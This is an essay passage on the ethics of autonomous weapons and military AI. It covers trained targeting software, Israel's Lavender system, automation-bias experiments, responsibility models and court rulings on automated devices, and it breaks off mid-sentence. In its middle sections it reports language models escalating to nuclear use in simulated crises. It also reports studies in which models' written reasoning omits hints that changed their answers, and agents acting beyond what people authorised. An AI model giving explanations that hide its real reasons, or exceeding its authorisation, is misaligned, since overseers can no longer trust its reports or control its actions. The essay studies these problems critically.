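For the second premise, Purves and colleagues rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that moral judgement doesn't work by general principles at all. If these philosophers are right, the objection doesn't depend on the current state of technology. Purves and colleagues say it would "hold in every possible world where there are minds and morality".

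Arkin's cemetery rule illustrates McDowell's point. It protects mourners, but also a mortar crew shelling a village from behind the gravestones. A programmer could add an exception for enemy soldiers who are firing weapons. That exception would also cover an honour guard firing a salute at a military funeral. She could add a clause about salutes, but McDowell would expect another awkward case after that.

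The first premise is more doubtful. People can't write down how they recognise a friend's face, yet engineers have trained programs to recognise faces. The essay in Philosophical Disquisitions makes this reply and points out that a program can infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases. It adds that a detailed enough copy of a human brain wouldn't need anyone to state the principles. Language models have since strengthened the reply. Given a description of the funeral, a current model would very probably classify the shots as a salute without having been given a rule about salutes.

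Purves and colleagues could answer that such a program only imitates the verdicts of people who exercise judgement. They suggest that judgement may require consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to revise one's principles and intuitions in light of each other, and they think computers can have none of these. But if judgement requires consciousness, it no longer matters whether moral principles can be listed completely, since a conscious machine might judge without a complete list and an unconscious one could not judge even with it.

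Bellaby (2021) points out in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that anyone who wants to write the rules also faces the difficulty that different moral theories recommend different rules. A utilitarian program would compare the taxi driver's death with the deaths that destroying the convoy might prevent, while a program with an absolute ban on killing civilians would not make the comparison. Somebody has to choose between them before the aircraft takes off, and the program can't make that choice itself.

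Another question is how much judgement is worth. Purves and colleagues accept that machines might make fewer factual mistakes than soldiers, and fewer practical ones, such as reacting too late. The critical essay gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no judgement that does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, the soldier would pick 15 more wrong targets than the machine. Purves and colleagues concede that this argument has some force, but their main answer is that an agent's reasons for killing also matter.

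### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues describe a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a particular ethnic group. His country's war is just, and he kills only people whom soldiers may lawfully kill. Purves and colleagues think it is still wrong in some way to send him to fight, because people who kill in war should do so for the right reasons, a requirement they trace back to Augustine. They are similarly uneasy about a sociopath who follows all the rules but can't appreciate any moral reason for them.

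Purves and colleagues think a machine is like the sociopath. To act for a reason, an agent must have beliefs and desires, or at least be able to regard something as counting in favour of an act. If machines can't do either, even a weapon that never hit the wrong target would not kill for the right reasons. Purves and colleagues say this objection always counts against using such weapons, but a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

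Soldiers also kill lawfully for bad reasons. A racist soldier commits no war crime if he attacks only combatants and uses lawful means, because legality under the law of war depends on what he attacked and what harm he expected, not on whether he enjoyed it. Acting for the right reasons is therefore a moral requirement that many lawful soldiers fail to meet.

Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped write the original argument, admit that it "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill? (2022)* argues that such machines are therefore preferable to ordinary troops, who are likely to act for the right reasons but may not. Soldiers would be preferable if they could all be relied on to have good motives.

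That conclusion needs a further assumption. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 killings, 80 for good reasons and 20 out of hatred. Using machines instead would remove the good reasons from 80 killings and the hatred from 20. On reasons alone, this would be an improvement only if removing hatred from a killing mattered more than four times as much as removing a good reason. Perhaps it does, but the fact that machines never hate anyone doesn't establish this.

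The right-reasons argument has an odd consequence for landmines. Purves and colleagues accept that it counts against a mine that can tell soldiers from children but not against an ordinary mine, because they think only the discriminating mine would choose whom to kill. They add that its better discrimination could outweigh the objection. But an ordinary mine also selects its victim, the person who steps on it. If the software in the discriminating mine has no beliefs or desires, it is hard to see why its selection needs good reasons when the pressure plate's does not.

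One could reply that only the people who laid the mines need good reasons. Robillard, who traces responsibility for these weapons back to people, rejects both of the arguments by Purves and colleagues. The philosopher James Simpson also considers the right-reasons argument unsound in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024). People don't object that a rifle has no reasons for killing, because the soldier who fires it has some. Like the objection based on what soldiers owe each other, the right-reasons argument works only if the machine is more than a tool but less than a full agent.

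A weaker version seems more defensible. The officer who sent the aircraft had a reason to attack convoys, and perhaps a reason to accept some risk to civilians, but none that concerned this taxi driver, because she didn't know he was there.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Arkin's programmers wrote each prohibition, so someone could read the list to see what the governor would block. Trained recognition software has no such list. Engineers feed labelled pictures to a program that contains millions of adjustable numbers. The program classifies each picture, and a procedure then changes the numbers slightly to reduce its errors. After many rounds, the numbers function as a rule for classifying pictures, but often nobody can say what the rule is.

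Engineers might train a weapon's program on 1,000 pictures of missile launchers and 1,000 of civilian lorries, with camouflage nets covering 950 of the launchers but only 20 of the lorries. If the program learned to call anything under a net a launcher, it would be right about 950 launchers and 980 lorries, or 96.5% of the pictures. An army that required 95% accuracy might accept the weapon, which would then attack farmers who put nets over their lorries to keep the load from blowing away.

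Nobody decided that the weapon should attack lorries under nets. To defend the claim that it only carries out people's rules, Heller would have to point to other things that people chose:

- the *data*, meaning the pictures and their labels
- the *objective*, meaning what the training rewards, such as how much worse it is to attack a lorry than to miss a launcher
- the *limits*, such as the area where the weapon may fly and the score it needs before attacking

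These are real decisions, and an investigator should ask who made them. But they are decisions to accept, within limits, whatever rule the training produces. A head teacher who appoints an examiner similarly does not decide each pupil's mark.

Bellaby thinks people remain responsible for a trained weapon because it can act only within the constraints they gave it. Yet he worries about blaming them for attacks they could not control or predict. He distinguishes such a weapon from a machine with real autonomy, which could reflect on its instructions and reject them. He argues that an army could not rely on that machine, so he would not allow either kind to replace people.

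His discussion of *signature strikes* suggests how difficult choosing the data could be. In these attacks, the United States targeted people without knowing their names, because their behaviour matched a pattern it associated with militants. If engineers trained a weapon on records of past strikes, it would learn whatever features the victims had in common, including any that had misled the analysts.

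Written limits matter more when they constrain a trained system, because nobody wrote the rule that system follows. Arkin's governor could in principle check a trained system's proposals, since the check doesn't depend on how the system produced them. The people who wrote the prohibitions could then say they had decided in advance that the weapon should never bomb a hospital. However, the prohibition works only if the weapon can locate hospitals. If it relies on trained software to recognise them, the written limit depends on another rule that nobody wrote.

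People can also correct a trained system after it makes a mistake. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots should be able to interpret human expressions of blame and respond appropriately, since they are certain to make errors. This would give people more influence over later attacks, but it would not protect the first farmer attacked by mistake.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

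A language model is also a trained system, but it produces text, so it can write a paragraph that compares civilian deaths with military advantage. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested what three language models would do in a simulated nuclear crisis and what reasons they would give. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

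Each model played the leader of a nuclear power in six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced its intended action and privately selected an action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw descriptions of them without numbers. Occasionally the simulation replaced a selected action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action had been replaced learned of the change.

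The models reached these levels of escalation:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% of games | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In the last column's results, Gemini selected all-out war once and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. According to Payne's main text, GPT-5.2 had selected something less extreme both times, and a simulated accident, determined by a random number, escalated its choice to all-out war. Some of his footnotes, however, describe the same two cases as GPT-5.2's own choice.

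When it was losing, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a minimal one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of moves.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and always used them in games with one. Its win rate against its rivals was zero without a deadline and 75% with one, while Claude's fell from 100% to a third. Payne warns that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was played both with and without one. There were also only 21 games, so a few different results would change the percentages noticeably.

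Earlier studies had suggested similar behaviour. Payne cites 2024 work by Rivera and colleagues, who found that several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts, and by Lamparth and colleagues, who found models more aggressive than human experts in a crisis between the United States and China. In 2025 Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros analysed nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in a repeated game where each player can cooperate with or betray the other. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them.

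The models in the nuclear games made selections and produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. Much of it reads like a person weighing reasons. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalating further, and on the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Payne comments that Claude's awareness of the danger did not lead to restraint.

Payne writes that describing the models as reasoning about their opponents is "not anthropomorphism, but direct observation". He directly observed only text and a list of moves. Sharkey would presumably put "deception" and "metacognition", two of Payne's terms, on the same list as Arkin's "guilt". Payne also calls the models' assessments of each other unprompted, although the rules required each model to assess its opponent's intentions and credibility on every turn. A model that has learned from histories and thrillers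 about the Cold War might also be writing what a leader in such a story would write.

Despite these doubts, something like weighing may still have taken place. The models' moves varied with the deadline and the opponent's record, which a good strategist would also take into account. Someone who follows Dennett, and attributes beliefs to anything whose behaviour can be reliably predicted by doing so, would have more reason to attribute them to these models than to a torpedo. But this doesn't settle whether the models weighed the considerations they wrote about.

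### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

When Arkin's governor blocks an attack, it reports the prohibition that applied. That report is reliable because the program checked that prohibition and stopped. But a language model produces an explanation of its answer in the same way as any other text, so the explanation is not guaranteed to describe what led to the answer.

Researchers have tested whether a language model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions. Their explanations supported A with arguments about the subject of the question and almost never mentioned the pattern.

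In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, the written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

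Similar omissions could matter a great deal in a military headquarters. An officer might ask a model whether to strike a building and mention that the general is keen to go ahead. The model could recommend the strike because of that remark, then write two careful pages on proportionality that don't mention it. The officer's staff could check every sentence without finding an error.

People also misreport their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality. A soldier who says he fired because he saw a weapon may be sincere but wrong about why he fired. If Purves and colleagues require soldiers to act for the right reasons, they can't establish that a soldier did so just by asking him.

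Testing a model is easier in one respect, because an army can give it the same case 1,000 times, with and without the remark about the general, and count how often the recommendation changes. It can also add civilians to the building and see whether the model recommends a strike less often. These tests would show which considerations affect the output, whatever the model writes about them. They would not show that the model cares about civilians, and they might miss a consideration that nobody thought to vary.

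In 2026 AI companies disclosed that some of their agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, had acted outside what people had authorised. In McFarland's sense the agents were still following their programming, since their trained software alone produced their actions. But the developers had asked for something else, which makes it harder to say that a machine only carries out its developers' will.

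## Lavender in Gaza: who decides when people approve a machine's list

In April 2024, journalists reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to list people in Gaza as potential bombing targets, and that officers had approved the names with very little checking. Lavender is a *decision-support system*, software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. It doesn't fire weapons, so the dispute is about whether the officers who approved its list decided anything themselves.

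### What the officers described and the army denied

The first detailed account came from Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an article for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

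According to the officers in *‘Lavender’*, engineers trained the program on data about known militants. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, according to a summary in Fortune (2024). The officers said it marked up to 37,000 people. The army also treated these people's homes as possible targets. A program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted the army when someone on the list came home, often to their family, according to The Conversation.

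The officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender and did not require them to find out why the program had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. +972 Magazine's follow-up article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, adds that officers did this knowing that Lavender was wrong about roughly 10% of the people it marked. Checking a target's sex would catch few of these errors. For example, if 100 names in 1,000 were wrong and 10 of those 100 belonged to women, the check would remove 10 mistakes and leave 90.

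The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a written response to the Guardian, which had published a report based on the same officers' testimony. The IDF said it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described what the journalists called a system as "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources to keep information about members of armed groups up to date, and said it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. According to the IDF, its directives require analysts to examine targets independently and verify that they meet the definitions in international law and the directives' own further restrictions. The IDF counts members of Hamas's armed wing, and anyone who takes a direct part in hostilities, as lawful targets.

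The military describes further checks before a strike. Its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and harm to civilians for each target. Staff consider the structure, its surroundings, nearby infrastructure and the possible effects on civilians, and choose a munition accordingly. Commanders judge proportionality on all the information they have before the strike, and the military says it does not attack if the expected harm is excessive. It says it investigates exceptional incidents, and it "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

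Some of this disagreement is about words, since a database that cross-references intelligence could also produce a score. UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman had publicly defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the military does not appear to deny that it uses digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes the military as acknowledging in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The military's own statements confirm that the database exists and that automated tools sped up targeting. The 37,000 names, the 10% error rate and the 20 seconds all come from unnamed officers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully check such claims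 without access to the military's systems.

A Washington Post investigation of December 2024, which NZ Herald reprinted, supports part of the officers' account. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people, many of them anonymously, and obtained documents. Three people said that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's Lavender score, as could frequently changing address and phone number. Families who repeatedly flee fighting also change address frequently. An intelligence official said that an officer had to sign off on every recommendation, and the Post found that vetting took from three minutes to five hours. But two people said that at the start of the war the army cut the number of human sources it required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops had attacked people without confirming the predictions.

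*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this investigation to argue that early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". That seems too strong, because although the Post found that many checks took longer, one of its sources said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male, as Abraham's officer had also described.

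### Outside the definition of an autonomous weapon

Even Lavender's critics don't call it an autonomous weapon. +972 Magazine says that Israel is not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza, and researchers at Utrecht University class Lavender as a decision-support system. A person intervened before each strike, if only for 20 seconds, so a treaty banning weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention would not apply to Lavender.

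Yet Lavender may have done more to determine who died than many of the weapons that such a treaty would ban. A Harpy's software picks out a radar, while Lavender listed individual people. If officers approved nearly every man on the list, the scores determined which men the army attacked. A government that wanted to keep an autonomous weapon after a ban could also add an operator who presses a key every 20 seconds. The Geneva talks have focused on weapons, although a 2025 draft text calls for states to guard against deferring too much to machines. The European Union's highest court has considered a similar question about banks that follow credit scores.

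Heller's claim that people do the deciding fits Lavender quite well in one respect. According to Kahn and colleagues, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Commanders also decided how many civilian deaths to accept. Zach Campbell, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, told +972 Magazine that how the army used these systems depended on "human decisions".

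But a commander who accepts everyone above a certain score has decided about a class of people, much like an officer who sets the threshold for a radar-seeking munition. She hasn't yet considered the taxi driver who scored highly because he had changed his phone twice. The army's procedures leave that to the officer who approves his name, and if that officer doesn't consider him either, perhaps nobody has.

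### What makes an approval a decision

Under the law, the officer's signature makes the strike a decision whether or not he reads the file, but it is harder to say when he has also exercised judgement.

The time a reviewer spends on each name matters mostly because it limits what he can check. A doctor might responsibly sign 180 repeat prescriptions in an hour, at 20 seconds each, because she knows the patients and a pharmacist has already checked the doses. Similarly, 20 seconds could be enough for a final signature on a file that analysts had worked on for five hours, but it is not enough to establish from scratch whether a stranger belongs to an armed group.

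The reported figures suggest that the army could have given its officers much more time. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre in the early days of the war. If 100 of them had worked on Lavender's names for eight hours a day, they could have spent an hour on each name and finished in about 46 days. Careful review would have been slow but possible, and the commanders who wanted targets faster decided how much time officers had.

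More time helps only if the officer can examine the information behind a prediction. Analysts could click through to that information, according to the Post, but the reports sent to senior commanders did not distinguish software predictions from human intelligence. One former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew the difference. A senior officer who approved a name might have thought he was confirming an analyst's conclusion when he was only accepting the software's score.

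The information about civilians could be just as poor. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A soldier described one such approximation to the Post. His unit had to estimate how many people still lived near about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, so analysts counted the mobile phones connected to a nearby tower and divided that number by the district's usual population. If the result was 25% or less, the program showed a green light, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb.

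Suppose 4,000 people normally live in a district and the analysts count 1,000 phones, so the light turns green. If only half of the people still there have a working phone, because the others are children or have flat batteries, 2,000 people remain, twice the limit. A commander could conscientiously weigh the green light against the value of the target and still misjudge the attack, because the district held far more people than he thought.

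The officer also has to be able to refuse. Suppose his unit must supply 50 targets by morning. He is allowed to reject any name, but he then has to find a replacement, probably from the same list, which takes time he doesn't have while his commander waits.

Records of actual refusals would therefore be better evidence than a rule that permits them, but a rejection rate alone doesn't show how well officers catch mistakes. Officers who reject 1% of the names might be catching every mistake if 1% are wrong, but they miss at least nine in ten if 10% are wrong. Officers who reject one name in ten at random will look strict but catch only about a tenth of the mistakes. An army could test its officers by adding the names of known civilians to a list in a training exercise and counting how many of those names they reject. The IDF's response to the Guardian describes the checks that analysts must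 make, but it gives no figure for how many names they rejected.

### Experiments on deference to automated advice

Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's output *automation bias*, and rejection of a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable *algorithm aversion*. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air-defence systems killed three people. Failures in the systems' automated tracking and identification contributed to the accidents, as did the crews' habit of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

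*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured deference in a military task by surveying 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly or fully obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation. The researchers described it as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and they randomised whether it was correct. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

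Participants changed their answer in 23% of cases. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to overestimate it. Telling participants that the algorithm had undergone extensive testing raised the rate by less than two percentage points. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right.

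Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages appear to be shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and skill in the practice rounds, and predicted that cadets would follow the advice 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

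Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably exaggerates people's distrust. They count someone as following advice only if she changes her answer. They also seem to have included almost all the easier rounds in which an algorithm gave advice. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of all rounds came with an algorithm's advice, which would make about 519 trials, and the researchers report 516. A cadet who answered correctly and then learned that the algorithm agreed would therefore count as having rejected its advice.

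The cadets' lower rate of deference is encouraging. It may come from their training, as the researchers suggest, but they did not test the cause, and the comparison group took the survey three years earlier. The cadets also identified more of the practice aircraft correctly, 77% compared with 52% for the public.

Much of this may not apply to Gaza. The participants formed their own view of each aircraft before they received any advice, whereas officers who worked from Lavender's list started with the machine's answer. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice by looking at the picture again, but an officer can't tell from a man's name, or in 20 seconds, whether he belongs to Hamas. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy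 varies. An officer who believes a list is right nine times out of ten is therefore strongly tempted to stop checking it.

Officers who signed after 20 seconds may have been following a policy rather than showing automation bias, if their superiors had approved the use of the list and required no further checks. Kahn and colleagues attribute mistakes to the organisation when its procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Training officers to be more sceptical would not fix a procedure that gave them no time to act on their doubts.

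### How much the operator contributes

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to calculate how much an operator contributes to an outcome. They compare an observer's uncertainty about the outcome before and after the observer learns what the machine advised, and attribute the remaining uncertainty to the operator.

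They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, a quantity from information theory. For an event that happens with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 for the toss of a fair coin and 0 for something certain. Let Z be whether a strike takes place and Y be the machine's advice. The operator's share is then

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the strike that remains once the advice is known.

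Suppose a program recommends a strike in half of all cases, and the operator overrules recommendations to strike as often as recommendations not to. Strikes then happen half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If she follows the advice 99% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits, and her share is 8%. If she follows it 80% of the time, her share is 72%.

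| How often the operator follows the advice | Her share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 0% | 0% |

An operator who ignores the advice and tosses a coin scores 100%, though she has exercised no judgement. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores 0%, because anyone who knows the advice can predict her decision.

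The result also depends on which cases one counts. Suppose a program scores 100,000 people and lists 2,000 of them, and officers reject 200 of the names. The officers' share is about 7% when measured over all 100,000 people. It rises to 100% when only the 2,000 names are counted, because the program's advice is the same for all of them and knowing it removes no uncertainty about the outcome. For a system like Lavender, the larger group is the fairer basis. The officers never considered the people the program left out, so the program alone determined the outcome for them.

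Douer and Meyer also calculated how much a perfectly rational operator would contribute alongside an automated weapon, depending on their sensitivity, or how well each could tell targets from other objects. If the machine was more than twice as sensitive as she was, her share fell below 20%, and at more than three times it was close to zero, because deferring to the machine gave better results. But if she and the machine's designers had very different standards for attacking, her share rose to between 40% and 50%, even when the machine was three times as sensitive. That might happen if she considered a civilian's death much worse than they did.

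They conclude that policies that keep a human in the loop can be misleading, since an operator may make the final decision and still have very little effect on the outcome. In their model, a veto and a confirmation step can even give the operator the same share. But the model ignores time, so it doesn't account for the soldier at the sentry gun who looks up from another screen too late to stop it.

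### Influence and blame

The 8% is an average over many cases, and it measures what Douer and Meyer call *causal responsibility*, the operator's actual contribution to outcomes. They distinguish this from moral and legal responsibility, so the figure does not mean that she deserves 8% of the blame. They also describe an older measure, which can be applied to a single strike. It counts how many other things would have had to be different for one person's action to make the difference. If the count is N, that person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1). When a strike could not have happened without the operator's approval, N is 0 and her responsibility is 1, or 100%.

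Neither number measures what she knew or how carefully she worked. Two officers might each approve 99% of a program's recommendations, one after reading every file for an hour and finding that the program is nearly always right, the other without reading any. They could have the same share, but if a name turns out to belong to a schoolteacher, only the second officer has clearly done something wrong.

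The remaining 92% doesn't belong to the machine in any moral sense either, because the machine's advice depends on people who chose the training data and decided what score was high enough. The formula counts their influence as the machine's because it passes through the advice. In Gaza, people also decided that one human source was enough to confirm a prediction, according to the Post's sources. The people who made these choices may have had far more influence over who died than the officer who signed, and an investigation of him alone would miss them.

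Douer and Meyer worry about operators who take the blame for a system they could hardly affect. An officer with 20 seconds and no file may have a reasonable complaint against the superiors who put him in that position. But if he knew that about one name in ten was wrong, he knew enough to ask for the file. How much blame he deserves depends partly on whether he asked and what would have happened to him if he had refused to sign without it.

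## Four court rulings on automatic devices and programs

Courts outside the military have also had to work out who decided something when a wire, a letter template or a program produced the result. The four rulings below come from the criminal law of assault, tax administration, contract law and data protection. None is law on weapons, and each court was settling a question under its own statute or doctrine. But the facts resemble those in the weapons dispute. In each case, someone had set a device or program going, and nobody had considered the particular case before it produced a result.

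### A pistol behind a garage door

Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo, California. Someone stole tools from him in March 1970, and in May he found pry marks on the garage doors. He mounted a loaded pistol inside, aimed it at the middle of the doors, and wired it to fire if one of them opened a few inches. Two days later, while he was out, two unarmed teenagers came to the house. One of them, 16-year-old Stephen, forced the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door open. The bullet hit him in the face, but he survived and later testified.

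A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon. On appeal he argued that he could lawfully have shot a burglar if he had been at home, so he could lawfully set a device to do it for him. Several American courts had accepted a version of this argument, excusing a person who set a trap gun if the intruder turned out to be someone he would have been justified in shooting in person.

In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California unanimously refused to adopt that exception in criminal cases. One reason was that the exception would make guilt depend on luck. Suppose two neighbours set identical trap guns, and one gun shoots an armed kidnapper while the other shoots a firefighter. Under the exception, the first neighbour would be innocent and the second guilty, although both had done the same thing.

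The court's other reason was that a person on the spot may realise he doesn't need to shoot, whereas deadly mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion". It also held that Ceballos would have lost even under the exception. Deadly force against a burglar was justified only if the burglary threatened death or serious injury, or reasonably seemed to, but there was nobody in the house for Stephen to hurt.

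Nobody in the case suggested that the pistol had decided anything. The court held Ceballos responsible for the shot, although he didn't know who would open the door. That fits Heller's view that the person who sets the rule is the one who acts. The court also condemned the device because nobody was there to judge whether the shot was necessary. This is close to what Heller's critics say about autonomous weapons, and it is compatible with Heller's view.

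The objection has less force in war, because a soldier may usually attack even a sleeping enemy combatant, whereas a householder has to see a burglar to know whether he is dangerous enough to shoot. Discretion is still needed to spare people whom nobody may attack, such as the wounded or a civilian who wanders into range. The court also objected to the absence of a person, not to the machinery. If Ceballos had watched the door through a camera and fired by remote control, he might still have been guilty, but he would have had a chance to see that Stephen was an unarmed boy. A soldier who must confirm the target before a sentry gun fires has the same chance to see who is there.

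### A tax letter that nobody read

Ceballos meant his pistol to fire, but Ian Celantano, an officer of the Australian Taxation Office in Hobart, sent a letter that he hadn't read and that didn't express what he meant.

In November 2014 a taxpayer named Joseph Pintarich owed the office A$1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. Celantano agreed by telephone that Pintarich could pay the tax by the end of January. According to Celantano's notes, the office would consider the interest in the meantime, but Pintarich may have thought that this payment would end the matter.

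Celantano then keyed some details into a template, and a computer system generated and sent the letter. The office agreed in the letter to accept $839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included an estimate of the interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him that he still owed most of the interest. He replied that the letter had already cancelled the interest, which would have saved him about $318,000, and that the office could not decide the same question twice.

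In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia rejected Pintarich's appeal by two judges to one. All three thought Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but they disagreed about whether anyone had made the decision it announced.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that nobody had decided to cancel the interest, because a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about the payment date but none about the interest. He even believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to cancel so much. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, and that people might now hesitate to rely on official letters, but they thought such mix-ups would be rare.

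AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) summarises the majority's two elements as requirements for a valid decision, but the majority accepted that the formula might not fit every issue. They discussed an earlier case in which two organisations had applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. By approving one application, the local council had also decided to refuse the other, even without any official considering the refusal.

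Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought the majority had taken their formula from the wrong kind of case. It came from a dispute about when a refugee tribunal's decision became final, in which the tribunal member had clearly made up his mind. Kerr agreed that the formula describes what decisions usually involve, but he warned that this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. Some Australian statutes provided that a computer program's decision stands as the agency's own. He argued that the law's idea of a decision has to allow for decisions that involve no human mental input.

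Kerr proposed that a court look instead at the circumstances, asking whether the conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. People can ignore a tax demand sent by a dog catcher. But Celantano had authority to cancel the interest, the office had given him Pintarich's request, and he was doing his ordinary job. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error in it, and signs it without checking. That official has made a decision, though not the one he intended. Kerr also thought that an agency should not be able to disown a letter by pointing to its officer's private thoughts. He doubted that such cases would stay rare.

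The mental process that the majority in *Pintarich* required for a decision resembles what Asaro and Heyns want before every use of force. But Asaro and Heyns blame the army when nobody has considered the particular victim, whereas the majority released the tax office from its own letter because it found that nobody had considered the interest. An army that borrowed the majority's reasoning could say that it never decided to bomb a clinic, because no officer had reached any conclusion about the clinic. The tax office could undo its mistake by treating the letter as having no effect, but an army cannot undo a bombing. In war it therefore seems better to follow Kerr in attributing the act to the organisation, and then to ask separately whether anyone exercised judgement.

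### Trades at 250 times the market price

Celantano could tell the court what he had been thinking when he created the letter, but in a Singapore dispute over cryptocurrency trades, no person had been thinking about the trades when they took place.

Quoine ran an exchange on which people swapped one cryptocurrency for another. B2C2, a trading company, used a program that placed orders there automatically. The program calculated its prices from other traders' orders, so it needed a fallback price for when there were none. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had designed nearly all of the program, set that price at 10 bitcoin for each unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

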